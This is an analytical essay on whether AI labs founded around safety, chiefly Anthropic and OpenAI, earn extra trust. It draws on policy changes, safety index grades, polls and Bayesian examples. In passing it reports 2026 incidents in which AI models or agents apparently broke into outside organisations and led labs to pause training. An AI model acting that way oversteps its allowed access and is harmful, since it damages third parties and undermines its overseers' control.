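Sacks was a venture capitalist who invested in startups, and LeCun worked at Meta, which had released open models, so both men stood to gain from lighter rules. Under the discounting principle, a listener should give their accusations less weight for the same reason that Sacks gives Anthropic's warnings less weight, but their interests don't show that they are wrong.

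A refusal that cost Anthropic money can still look strategic. An analysis from a centre at Fudan University in Shanghai describes the two limits Anthropic defended against the Pentagon as "recognizable markers of its responsible corporate profile" that gradually became part of its brand. A company whose customers value its principles may expect to earn back the money it loses by refusing a contract, so the loss is weaker evidence of conviction than its size suggests.

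### The dropped promise to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a series of if-then commitments. If a model became capable enough to help someone make biological weapons, for example, the company would introduce stricter safeguards, and if it couldn't introduce them in time, it would pause. On 24 February 2026 it replaced the policy with a third version that left out the promise to pause.

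Anthropic gave three reasons for the change. First, its tests often couldn't show whether a model had passed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but this didn't prove that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Second, American politics had turned against regulation. Third, no company could meet the strictest requirements alone. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which considers it "currently not possible" to secure a model against the most capable state hackers. Semafor quotes an executive who said it made no sense to make commitments alone if competitors were "blazing ahead".

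Anthropic gives a values-driven motive for dropping the promise. According to Williams and Freund's summary, it argues that if it paused alone, less responsible developers could take the lead and it would lose its ability to do safety research. Its founders gave much the same argument for starting the company, so people who rejected it then have no reason to accept it now. Dropping the promise also protected Anthropic's sales, so even a company that cared nothing about safety would have had reason enough to do it.

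A stakeholder-driven explanation is also possible, because the Pentagon was threatening Anthropic's contract that same week. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* cites a source who denied any connection. The denial is plausible, because the Pentagon objected to limits on how it could use the models, and dropping a promise about how Anthropic develops them would not have met its demand.

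In his commentary *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3: A Matter of Trust*, Zvi Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic abandoned many commitments, including one not to go ahead if that would be dangerous. He notes that Holden Karnofsky, who advocated the changes, wasn't at the company when it made the commitments. The experiment on an earlier chief executive's petition suggests that people may not excuse the company for that reason.

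Williams and Freund report that some people lost trust in Anthropic because they had thought the promise was binding, and the company hadn't corrected them. The policy had always included an exception. The 2023 version allowed the company to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless competitor about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, published in 2024, extended the exception to any competitor that was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

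Williams and Freund disliked Anthropic's new policy at first but came to think better of it. They reasoned that the company could have kept its promise and fallen behind, or kept it and used the exception, which would have tempted it to play down the extra risk of its models. They preferred that it drop the promise and explain why. Anthropic also kept its existing safeguards and promised to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. Williams and Freund still think the change makes the company more likely to release a dangerous model, but they worried about this less than others did, partly because they had never expected Anthropic to pause.

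The people who felt betrayed had given Anthropic credit for a firm promise. Williams and Freund knew the details, which had made them more sceptical of the old policy, so they were less angry about the new one.

Anthropic did pause some training six months later without a binding promise (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). But it did so after the summer's incidents, as OpenAI did, so the pause reveals little about which lab is more sincere.

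### What outside assessors found

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades AI companies on both their stated intentions and their conduct in its *AI Safety Index* (2026). For the summer edition, seven experts in AI and its governance graded nine companies on evidence the institute had collected up to 3 June. The table shows the grades for five of the companies. For two domains, risk assessment and current harms, the institute asked for evidence of what companies had done rather than what they had promised.

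| Domain | Main evidence | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Tests of dangerous capabilities, by the company and by outsiders | C+ | C+ | C+ | D+ | D- |
| Current harms | Safety benchmarks, incidents, privacy and military use | B- | C | C | D- | F |
| Safety frameworks | Published policies for managing severe risks | B- | C+ | C | C- | D |
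| Existential safety | Strategy and research for controlling future AI | D+ | D+ | D | F | F |
| Governance and accountability | Legal structure and protection for whistleblowers | B | C | C- | D+ | F |
| Information sharing | Openness about models, incidents and policy positions | B+ | B- | B- | D+ | D |
| Overall | | C+ | C | C | D+ | F |

Anthropic does better on conduct as well as on stated intent, but not in every area. It clearly leads on current harms, but the three leading companies all received a C+ for risk assessment, and the institute puts OpenAI slightly ahead there. Anthropic's largest lead, a full grade, is in governance. That grade partly depends on legal structure, which Anthropic's founders chose with safety in mind, so part of its score reflects how the company was founded.

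OpenAI's founders also gave safety as a reason for starting it, yet it received the same grades as Google DeepMind in both domains that cover conduct. As far as anyone can tell from so few companies, being founded on safety doesn't reliably go with better conduct. The institute also found that reassuring statements by the leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI didn't match the companies' commercial conduct, which makes stated commitments "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice".

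The index has other limits. The institute couldn't verify what companies reported about themselves and had to assume it was true, so even the grades for conduct depend partly on the companies' own claims. The reviewers also knew which company they were grading, and a lab's reputation could have influenced them. Finally, the institute collected its evidence before the summer's break-ins.

Anthropic kept the C+ overall grade it had received in the winter 2025 edition after dropping its promise to pause. One reviewer nevertheless wrote that the retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports the index's finding that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped such promises. Another reviewer accused companies of "safety-washing" by marketing their products as safer than competitors'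 when the differences on the largest risks were marginal. None of the nine companies scored above a D+ on existential safety, the subject that the founders of the safety-founded labs said worried them most.

### Whether a good reputation draws scrutiny

King and McDonnell (2015), in *Good Firms, Good Targets*, used data on boycotts to test whether a good reputation protects a company from activists or attracts them. Sharon Gilad, who reviewed the study for the legal scholarship site Jotwell, explains that it measured corporate social responsibility by the number of announcements a company had made in the previous six months. Companies with more announcements or better reputations were more likely to face a boycott.

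King and McDonnell suggest two reasons why activists target admired companies. A company that presents itself as responsible raises expectations, so people notice more when it falls short, and activists get more publicity by attacking a widely admired company. Gilad points out that a good reputation mainly reflects profits and commercial success, so she is not surprised that activists choose famous companies. She finds the result for CSR announcements more troubling, unless the announcements are a poor guide to how companies behave and activists can see that.

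McDonnell, Soule and King (2017), in *Taking Aim*, argue that activists are most likely to target the companies that have been most receptive or most resistant to past challenges, and least likely to target those in between. They tested this on 300 large companies over fifteen years. Abito, Diermeier and Besanko (2019), in *Target Selection by Activists and the Structure of Competition*, used a mathematical model in which an activist choosing between companies in different industries tends to pick the one with the weaker reputation or the one more sensitive about its reputation. A lab founded on safety is probably more sensitive, because it has built its reputation on safety and depends on employees and customers who care about it.

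The AI index appears to contain an example of a company's reputation attracting extra scrutiny. Between 2024 and 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all reversed earlier bans on military use, and xAI promised to deploy its models in the military "without ideological constraints". Yet the reviewers explicitly weighed only Anthropic's military work, and they criticised its "questionable military engagements" even though it had refused to allow domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. Reputation may not fully explain this, since Anthropic was also early to seek national security work, and press reports had linked its technology to a strike on a school. The reviewers still gave Anthropic the highest grade in that domain, so the extra scrutiny doesn't seem to have hurt its grade much.

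Scrutiny from officials might work differently, because officials respond to companies that oppose their policies. Lee argues in his column that Anthropic's principles made it a White House target, and Sacks did hold it mainly responsible for state regulation. But Anthropic might have drawn the same attack by lobbying for those state laws without mentioning its mission.

### Judging by conduct instead of origin

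In Jones and Davis's theory, an observer infers a motive by comparing what someone did with what they could have done instead. Specialists are better placed to make that comparison because they know what other labs do and can look up what a company promised before. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four revisions between April and July 2026, as many as in the previous two and a half years. A specialist can compare the versions and see which commitments disappeared. Outside testers can also examine the models, and Anthropic names the UK's AI Security Institute, its American counterpart and METR among those that have done so.

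Few voters have time for any of this. Those who know anything about a lab may know only who started it and why, and many voters don't know even that.

The founding story should matter much less to a specialist than to a voter, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose sincere labs are 1.5 times as likely as insincere ones to have been founded on safety, and 10 times as likely to let outsiders publish damaging test results. A voter who is 50% confident that a lab is sincere, and learns only that it was founded on safety, becomes 60% confident. A specialist who also starts at 50% and sees the lab allow damaging results to be published reaches 91% without the founding story and 94% with it, a gain of 3 points compared with the voter's 10.

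Specialists still disagree, partly because a lab's conduct is better evidence of how careful it is than of why. Sacks could accept every grade in the index and still believe Anthropic wants to shut out its competitors. Specialists also depend on the labs for much of what they know. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic sets its own safety goals, judges its own progress and decides what to remove from its risk reports before publishing them. Readers who already doubt the company's motives have reason to wonder what it removed.

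## The argument that safety-founded labs get extra benefit of the doubt, premise by premise

The prediction that people will give safety-founded labs extra benefit of the doubt depends on five premises:

1. People know why the founders started the lab.
2. They think the founders acted freely and at some cost to themselves, and weren't just looking for a place in the market.
3. What researchers found about donations and social programmes also holds for a company that limits a danger it creates.
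4. Credit for the founding extends to each later safety claim, including claims the lab makes after an incident.
5. The credit survives when the lab's conduct conflicts with its claims.

All five premises have to hold for the same person. Someone who knows why Anthropic's founders left OpenAI but thinks they mainly wanted to get rich won't give the lab extra credit, and neither will someone who would admire the founders but has never heard of them.

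### Whether people know the founding story

Most Americans probably don't know why Anthropic was founded. In March 2026, 47% of registered voters had heard of the company, and fewer must know why it exists. This would shrink any effect of the founding story on average opinion, as an example with mostly invented numbers shows. Suppose that of every 100 voters, 47 have heard of the lab, 16 know the founders' reasons, and 8 think better of the lab because of them. If those 8 rate it a full point higher on a seven-point scale, the average for all 100 rises by only 0.08 points. An ordinary national poll would probably miss that difference, so the founding story could still affect people who know it even if polls show no advantage.

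A voter may also have gathered from the news that Anthropic is the careful AI lab without knowing anything about its founding. But the people who praised Anthropic in Slingshot Strategies' survey credited it for something it had done, its stand on military use and surveillance.

Officials, AI researchers and journalists who cover the industry are more likely to know the story, but they don't seem to trust AI companies much more than the general public does. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026) cites a 2025 Pew survey in which 59% of the American public and 55% of AI experts had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reports an older survey in which machine learning researchers rated their trust in technology companies at 0.98 on a scale from 0 to 3, compared with 1.33 for the American public. The two groups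 answered differently worded questions, however. Both surveys covered companies in general, so the experts may still trust particular labs more.

The premise therefore holds for most specialists but not for most voters. It may or may not hold for business customers, who choose between labs but may not follow AI closely. No published survey seems to have asked them.

### Whether the founding looks free and costly

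It is easy to accept that the founders of OpenAI and Anthropic acted freely, because no scandal of their own forced them. It is harder to show that they gave up much. Anthropic's founders left good jobs, but ambitious people in the technology industry often do that to start competitors. A reputation for safety also sets a lab apart from its rivals. A commentary in Fast Company Middle East raises the question of whether AI companies' marketing staff are letting "fear and doom define their brands".

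Statements of purpose are weak evidence against this suspicion. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) explains that everyone wants the benefits of making a commitment without the burden of keeping it. It recommends also looking at what organisations reveal in their ordinary business and at practices such as allowing audits. A restrictive legal form is also stronger evidence than a mission statement.

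The argument can hold even if people think the founders also had business motives. In Groza and colleagues' experiments, people accepted strategic motives alongside values-driven ones. Someone can believe that Anthropic's founders expected safety to sell and still think their worry about AI was real. The premise fails only for people who think the worry is a cover for something else, as David Sacks does when he accuses Anthropic of using fear to shut out competitors.

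Nobody knows how many people think this way about a particular lab. Verasight's respondents were far more likely to call AI companies' proposals for regulation self-serving than protective, but they were judging the whole industry. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) asks more directly whether people trust the creators of large language models to "put safety over profits", but it names OpenAI only as an example and averages the answers with those to two other questions, one of them about whether creators can control their AI. The score therefore mixes belief in a company's motives with belief in its competence. Putting safety first is also a stricter test than sincerity, because a lab could care about safety and still sometimes choose profit.

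Whether a safety-founded lab gets extra benefit of the doubt depends more on the observer than on the lab. OpenAI's original nonprofit structure is the best evidence that founders gave something up to start a lab, and OpenAI has since changed that structure.

### From a donation to a dangerous product

In the experiments, the fictional Mayetta Food and Beverage Corporation gave money to remedy an environmental problem. An AI lab might instead limit its own product, for example by holding back a model that criminals could use to attack a hospital's computers. These acts differ in several ways that could affect how people judge them.

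Readers can see what Mayetta gave, but a lab that holds back a model has no visible result to show. If the attack never happens, outsiders have mostly the lab's word that it was possible. In the proactive version of the story, Mayetta also didn't cause the problem it was paying to fix, while the lab built the model it is protecting people from. A lab that calls its model too dangerous to release is also telling customers and investors that the model is powerful, whereas a donation doesn't advertise Mayetta's food. Groza and colleagues list the narrow range of programmes they tested as a limitation.

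A closer comparison would be a food company that withdraws its best-selling sauce after finding a contaminant that nobody else had noticed. Participants in Nickerson and colleagues' experiments judged corrective programmes like this one the most sincere. By contrast, Yoon and colleagues' cigarette manufacturer made itself look worse by advertising its support for cancer charities. The difference may depend on whether people think the company should be selling the product at all. Customers who like the sauce will be glad the company withdrew a bad batch, but people who think nobody should sell cigarettes won't be impressed by anything the manufacturer does about cancer.

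Opinion of AI is divided in the same way. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that The Straits Times reported in September 2026, 39% of Americans said AI was having a negative impact on society, 11% said the impact was positive, and the rest weren't sure or didn't answer. To the 39%, a lab that limits its models may look more like the cigarette manufacturer than the food company.

*Transparency and Public Communication Foster Trust in AI Companies* (Prissé, Mussagulova and Ho, 2025) reports an experiment that directly tested what makes people trust AI companies. In February 2024, 600 adults in Singapore graded short descriptions of unnamed companies. Each description gave one of three levels for each of five features. Each participant graded 40 companies, and the researchers discarded the first 13 grades as practice. The table shows how many points each feature added to a company's grade compared with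 that feature's worst level. A company at the worst level of all five features had an estimated grade of about 2.9.

| Feature | Worst level | Middle level | Best level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explaining the technology | No explanation | Selective explanations: +0.87 | Full explanations: +1.82 |
| Benevolence | No vision of the benefits to society, ignores customers' feedback | Has the vision, ignores feedback: +0.69 | Has the vision, uses feedback: +1.52 |
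| Standards | The company's own | National: +0.47 | International: +0.62 |
| Training data | A little, from public sources | A lot, from public sources: +0.43 | A little, designed for the task: +0.02 |
| Reliability | Works in standard conditions | Also in some complex ones: +0.12 | Also in many complex ones: +0.14 |

The middle level of benevolence is closest to a founding mission, because the company has a vision for society but doesn't act on what people tell it. The vision added 0.69 points, and listening to customers added another 0.84. Good intentions therefore helped, but a company gained more by explaining its technology. Benevolence also added more when the company gave full explanations. Prissé and colleagues conclude that people trust what a company says when its actions support it.

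The results for standards are less encouraging for labs that write their own safety policies, because a company's own standards did worst of the types tested. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and its equivalents at other labs were all written by the companies themselves.

The experiment is a limited test of the premise. Prissé and colleagues deliberately left out any story about the company to keep the task easy, so participants didn't learn why it was founded. The vision covered the benefits of AI but not its dangers. People who grade 27 bare lists in a row may notice differences that they would overlook in the news. Still, the direction of the earlier findings seems to carry over, because people trust an AI company more if it seems to care about society. The effect sizes don't carry over, because blame probably accounts for much of them.

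### Later claims, including those made after an incident

Suppose a lab has earned some credit for its founding and now announces that outside testers have approved its new model. For the argument to hold, that credit must make people more likely to believe the announcement. There is some evidence that a good impression doesn't carry over to specific judgements in this way. Dorsch and Deroy (2024) gave 478 people a text presenting guidelines for either "trustworthy" or "reliable" AI, then asked them to judge three situations involving AI in cars. People who read about trustworthy AI thought it more benevolent, but the label made no significant difference to how people judged the situations.

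People who know a lot about AI may give any lab little credit for safety claims. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) asked AI researchers to imagine working for a technology company ten years from now and coming to believe that its largest model had subjective experience, meaning that it could feel. They then rated their support for the project from −2 to +2. Support averaged 0.54 among those told that the project had safeguards, 0.52 among those told nothing about safeguards, and −0.60 among those told that it had none.

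The researchers evidently didn't judge a project better for having safeguards but judged it much worse for lacking them, perhaps because they assumed any such project would have them. The scenario was about AI that can feel, not dangerous AI, so it is only a parallel. But Kokkoris and Kamleitner found the same pattern for brands, which were hurt by seeming inauthentic but not helped by seeming authentic. If the pattern holds for safety claims, a lab's founding story would help it little in ordinary times, because people would expect the same care from any lab.

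The best reply is that the founding can matter without making any single claim more convincing, because an observer who starts out more confident in a lab ends up more confident after the same announcement. Someone who trusted Anthropic more in June because of its founding could therefore still trust it more in September, after the labs reacted to the summer's break-ins by restricting their own training.

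That reply works for claims about a lab's intentions, but after an incident most claims are about its competence, such as "We have fixed our test environment." Suppose an observer is 80% sure that a safety-founded lab means well and 60% sure about another lab, and thinks each has a 50% chance of being able to control its models. If a safety measure works only when the lab both means it and can carry it out, and the two are independent, she gives the safety-founded lab's measure a 40% chance of working and the other lab's a 30% chance. If both labs then have an accident, and her confidence in their control falls to 20% while her view of their intentions stays the same, those chances fall to 16% and 12%. The safety-founded lab's advantage shrinks from 10 points to 4.

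Many people would rather not depend on a lab's intentions at all. Ipsos' *Are the latest AI safeguards enough?* reported that most Americans supported the voluntary AI commitments technology companies made at the White House in 2023, but many didn't trust the companies to develop AI responsibly. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reported that voters surveyed in June 2026 preferred government-led safety standards to company-led ones by 62% to 24%. The institute campaigns on AI policy and may have worded the survey to suit its position, but the gap is wide.

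Credit for being founded on safety can make people trust a lab's stated intentions more, including after an incident. It does much less to make them believe the lab's claims that a problem is under control.

### When conduct conflicts with the claims

The labs can change their own promises whenever they like. According to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), no institution can make a leading lab modify, delay or withdraw a release. No outside body held OpenAI to account in 2024 when it dissolved its superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI much more capable than people, and senior safety researchers left. Commercial pressure makes such changes likely. Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* reports the argument that even a company that starts out caring about safety has to behave like a profit maximiser, because investors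 and suppliers of computing won't tolerate commitments that reduce their returns.

People who know a lab's origin are also the most likely to notice when it doesn't live up to it. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many members worry about the dangers of AI, compares Anthropic's conduct with its founding statements. It claims that Anthropic committed to sounding the alarm if the evidence was bad but never made clear how it would decide to stop. It also claims that Anthropic hid clauses in its severance agreements that stopped departing employees from criticising it, and dropped them only after a public outcry over similar clauses at OpenAI. A typical voter who can't tell the labs apart won't have heard these claims.

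The argument assumes that people know the founding story and that credit survives conflicting conduct. Its most serious problem is that these two premises are hard to satisfy together. Voters can't give credit for a founding they don't know about, and the specialists who do know about it also know which promises the lab has changed.

Some specialists still think well of Anthropic. Williams and Freund came to prefer the company's open withdrawal of its promise to pause, and the Future of Life Institute's reviewers gave it the same overall grade afterwards. People who accepted the founders' reasoning that careful developers need to stay among the leaders can use it to excuse almost any retreat that keeps the lab competitive. Their trust will last, but it will no longer be much evidence about the lab, because a lab that had lost interest in safety could make the same retreats and give the same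 reason.

Bayes' rule gives a rough idea of how strongly a broken promise must count against a safety-founded lab to erase its advantage. Suppose an observer starts 70% sure that a safety-founded lab is sincere and 50% sure about another lab. Both then lobby against a safety law, which insincere labs are four times as likely to do as sincere ones. Her confidence falls to 37% for the safety-founded lab and 20% for the other, so the first keeps an advantage. But she might reason that a lab sincerely founded for safety would hardly ever do this. If an insincere safety-founded lab is 9.3 times as likely to lobby this way as a sincere one, her confidence in that lab also falls to 20%. The advantage therefore disappears when this ratio is about 2.3 times as high for the safety-founded lab as for the other, and above that she trusts the safety-founded lab less. These numbers are invented, but the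 experiment with Clorox and Monsanto suggests that people find the same contradiction more hypocritical in a company they trusted.

The premise holds for small conflicts and for people who accept the case for building dangerous technology carefully, but not for specialists who believed a specific promise and then saw the lab drop it.

### Predictions

If this is right, the effect of being founded on safety should vary with the audience and the kind of failure. In the table, extra credit means a better judgement than a lab without a safety mission would get in the same situation.

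| Situation | People who don't know the founding story | People who know it | Evidence from 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safety claim, no incident | None | A little, if they believe the founders | Polls fit the prediction for people who don't know the story |
| First failure, cause unclear | None | The most extra credit | None that compares labs before and after |
| First failure, lab plainly at fault | None | Little, or less than none if it broke a promise about safety | Specialists' mixed reaction when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause |
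| Repeated failures | None, and less trust in every AI company | Less each time | None that compares labs before and after |

The prediction for people who don't know the story holds up reasonably well. In the polls of the general public, Anthropic and OpenAI did no better than Google's and Microsoft's AI brands. The News International's *75% don't trust Anthropic's CEO, new survey finds* (2026) reports that about as many young Americans in the CNBC survey distrusted Mark Zuckerberg of Meta as distrusted Sam Altman of OpenAI. Zuckerberg didn't found Meta out of concern about AI, and that doesn't seem to have made them distrust him more.

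An unclear cause leaves room to interpret the lab's motives, but when the fault is plain, knowing the founders meant well doesn't change what happened. Research at the University at Buffalo's School of Management found a similar limit for AI systems. Users who had read that a system was highly competent forgave its small mistakes more readily, but a major mistake destroyed their trust whatever they had read. The study was about trust in a system's ability, so it supports the prediction only by analogy.

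People who can't tell the labs apart will probably blame all of them for an incident at one. If OpenAI's agents break into another company, Anthropic would probably lose some trust too. The 2026 polls give this prediction little support, since they show only small changes in opinion of AI over the summer. But opinion was already poor, so it had less room to fall, and polls about AI in general aren't a good measure of trust in the companies.

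Specialists' reaction to Anthropic's dropped promise is the best evidence about people who know the story, but it is limited. It consists of published comments, and people who choose to comment are more likely to have strong views. It also concerns a change of policy, which people may judge differently from an accident.

### A safety-founded lab that reports its own incident

After Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that its models had breached three organisations, people could judge both the breaches and the company's decision to report them.

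Communication advice favours reporting. MIT Sloan Management Review's *The PR Power of Fessing Up* argues that companies do better when they disclose bad news themselves than when they apologise after someone has discovered it. The experiments on inoculation and honest hypocrites suggest the same. But people can only blame a lab for incidents they know about, so a lab that reports its own accidents may look more dangerous than one that keeps quiet.

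How much credit a lab deserves for reporting its own incident depends mainly on whether the incident would have come out anyway. Suppose that insincere labs, being less careful, are twice as likely to have such an incident. If nobody else was likely to discover it, perhaps 60% of sincere labs and 20% of insincere ones would report it. An observer who was 50% confident that the lab was sincere before the incident should then be 60% confident. If reporters were about to find out, perhaps 90% of sincere labs and 75% of insincere ones would report it first, and her confidence should fall to 38%. That is still higher than the 17% she should reach if the lab had kept quiet and reporters had exposed it.

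Anthropic's report came in the same month as the break-in at Hugging Face, when reporters and officials had a new reason to ask every lab about similar incidents. Observers could reasonably place the report somewhere between the two cases.

The lab's founding affects only the starting figure in this calculation. An observer who began 70% confident because of the founders' reasons would end at 78% if the incident could have stayed secret and at 58% if it couldn't. Any lab that reported the same incident in the same circumstances would deserve the same change in opinion. A voter who knows nothing about the founding is likely to remember only that an AI company's models broke into other organisations, and to think worse of the company for it.

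### A stricter rule from a lab without a safety mission

Suppose a lab without a safety mission is the first to promise not to release a model until an independent body approves it, and a safety-founded lab makes the same promise six months later. This is plausible because labs of different origins behave similarly enough. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored companies on what they had publicly done to keep their 2023 promises. OpenAI got 83%, Anthropic 80%, Google 77%, Microsoft 73% and Meta 67%. The two safety-founded labs, OpenAI and Anthropic, scored highest, but Google was much closer to Anthropic than to Meta.

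An observer who follows the industry should learn more from the lab that adopted the rule first, because nobody expected it to. Say she is 40% sure that this lab is sincere and 60% sure that the safety-founded one is. If 30% of sincere labs without a safety mission would adopt the rule unprompted and 5% of insincere ones would, her confidence in the first lab rises to 80%. By the time the safety-founded lab follows, customers and officials have begun to expect the rule, so perhaps 90% of sincere labs and 60% of insincere ones would adopt it. Her confidence in the safety-founded lab rises only to 69%, so she now trusts it less than the lab that took a costly step unprompted.

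The safety-founded lab may also suffer from the comparison, as the selfish volunteer did in Newman and Cain's experiment. The stricter rule shows what a lab could have done, and observers may ask why the lab that talked most about safety didn't do it earlier.

Real observers might give the other lab much less credit than the calculation suggests. If Meta announced the rule in its own advertisements, people who already distrusted it might think worse of it, as Yoon and colleagues' students did when Exxon advertised its environmental work. Meta would probably do better if the independent body made the announcement. In Prissé and colleagues' experiment, people also graded companies higher for following outside standards than for following their own, though the descriptions didn't include who had founded the company or why.
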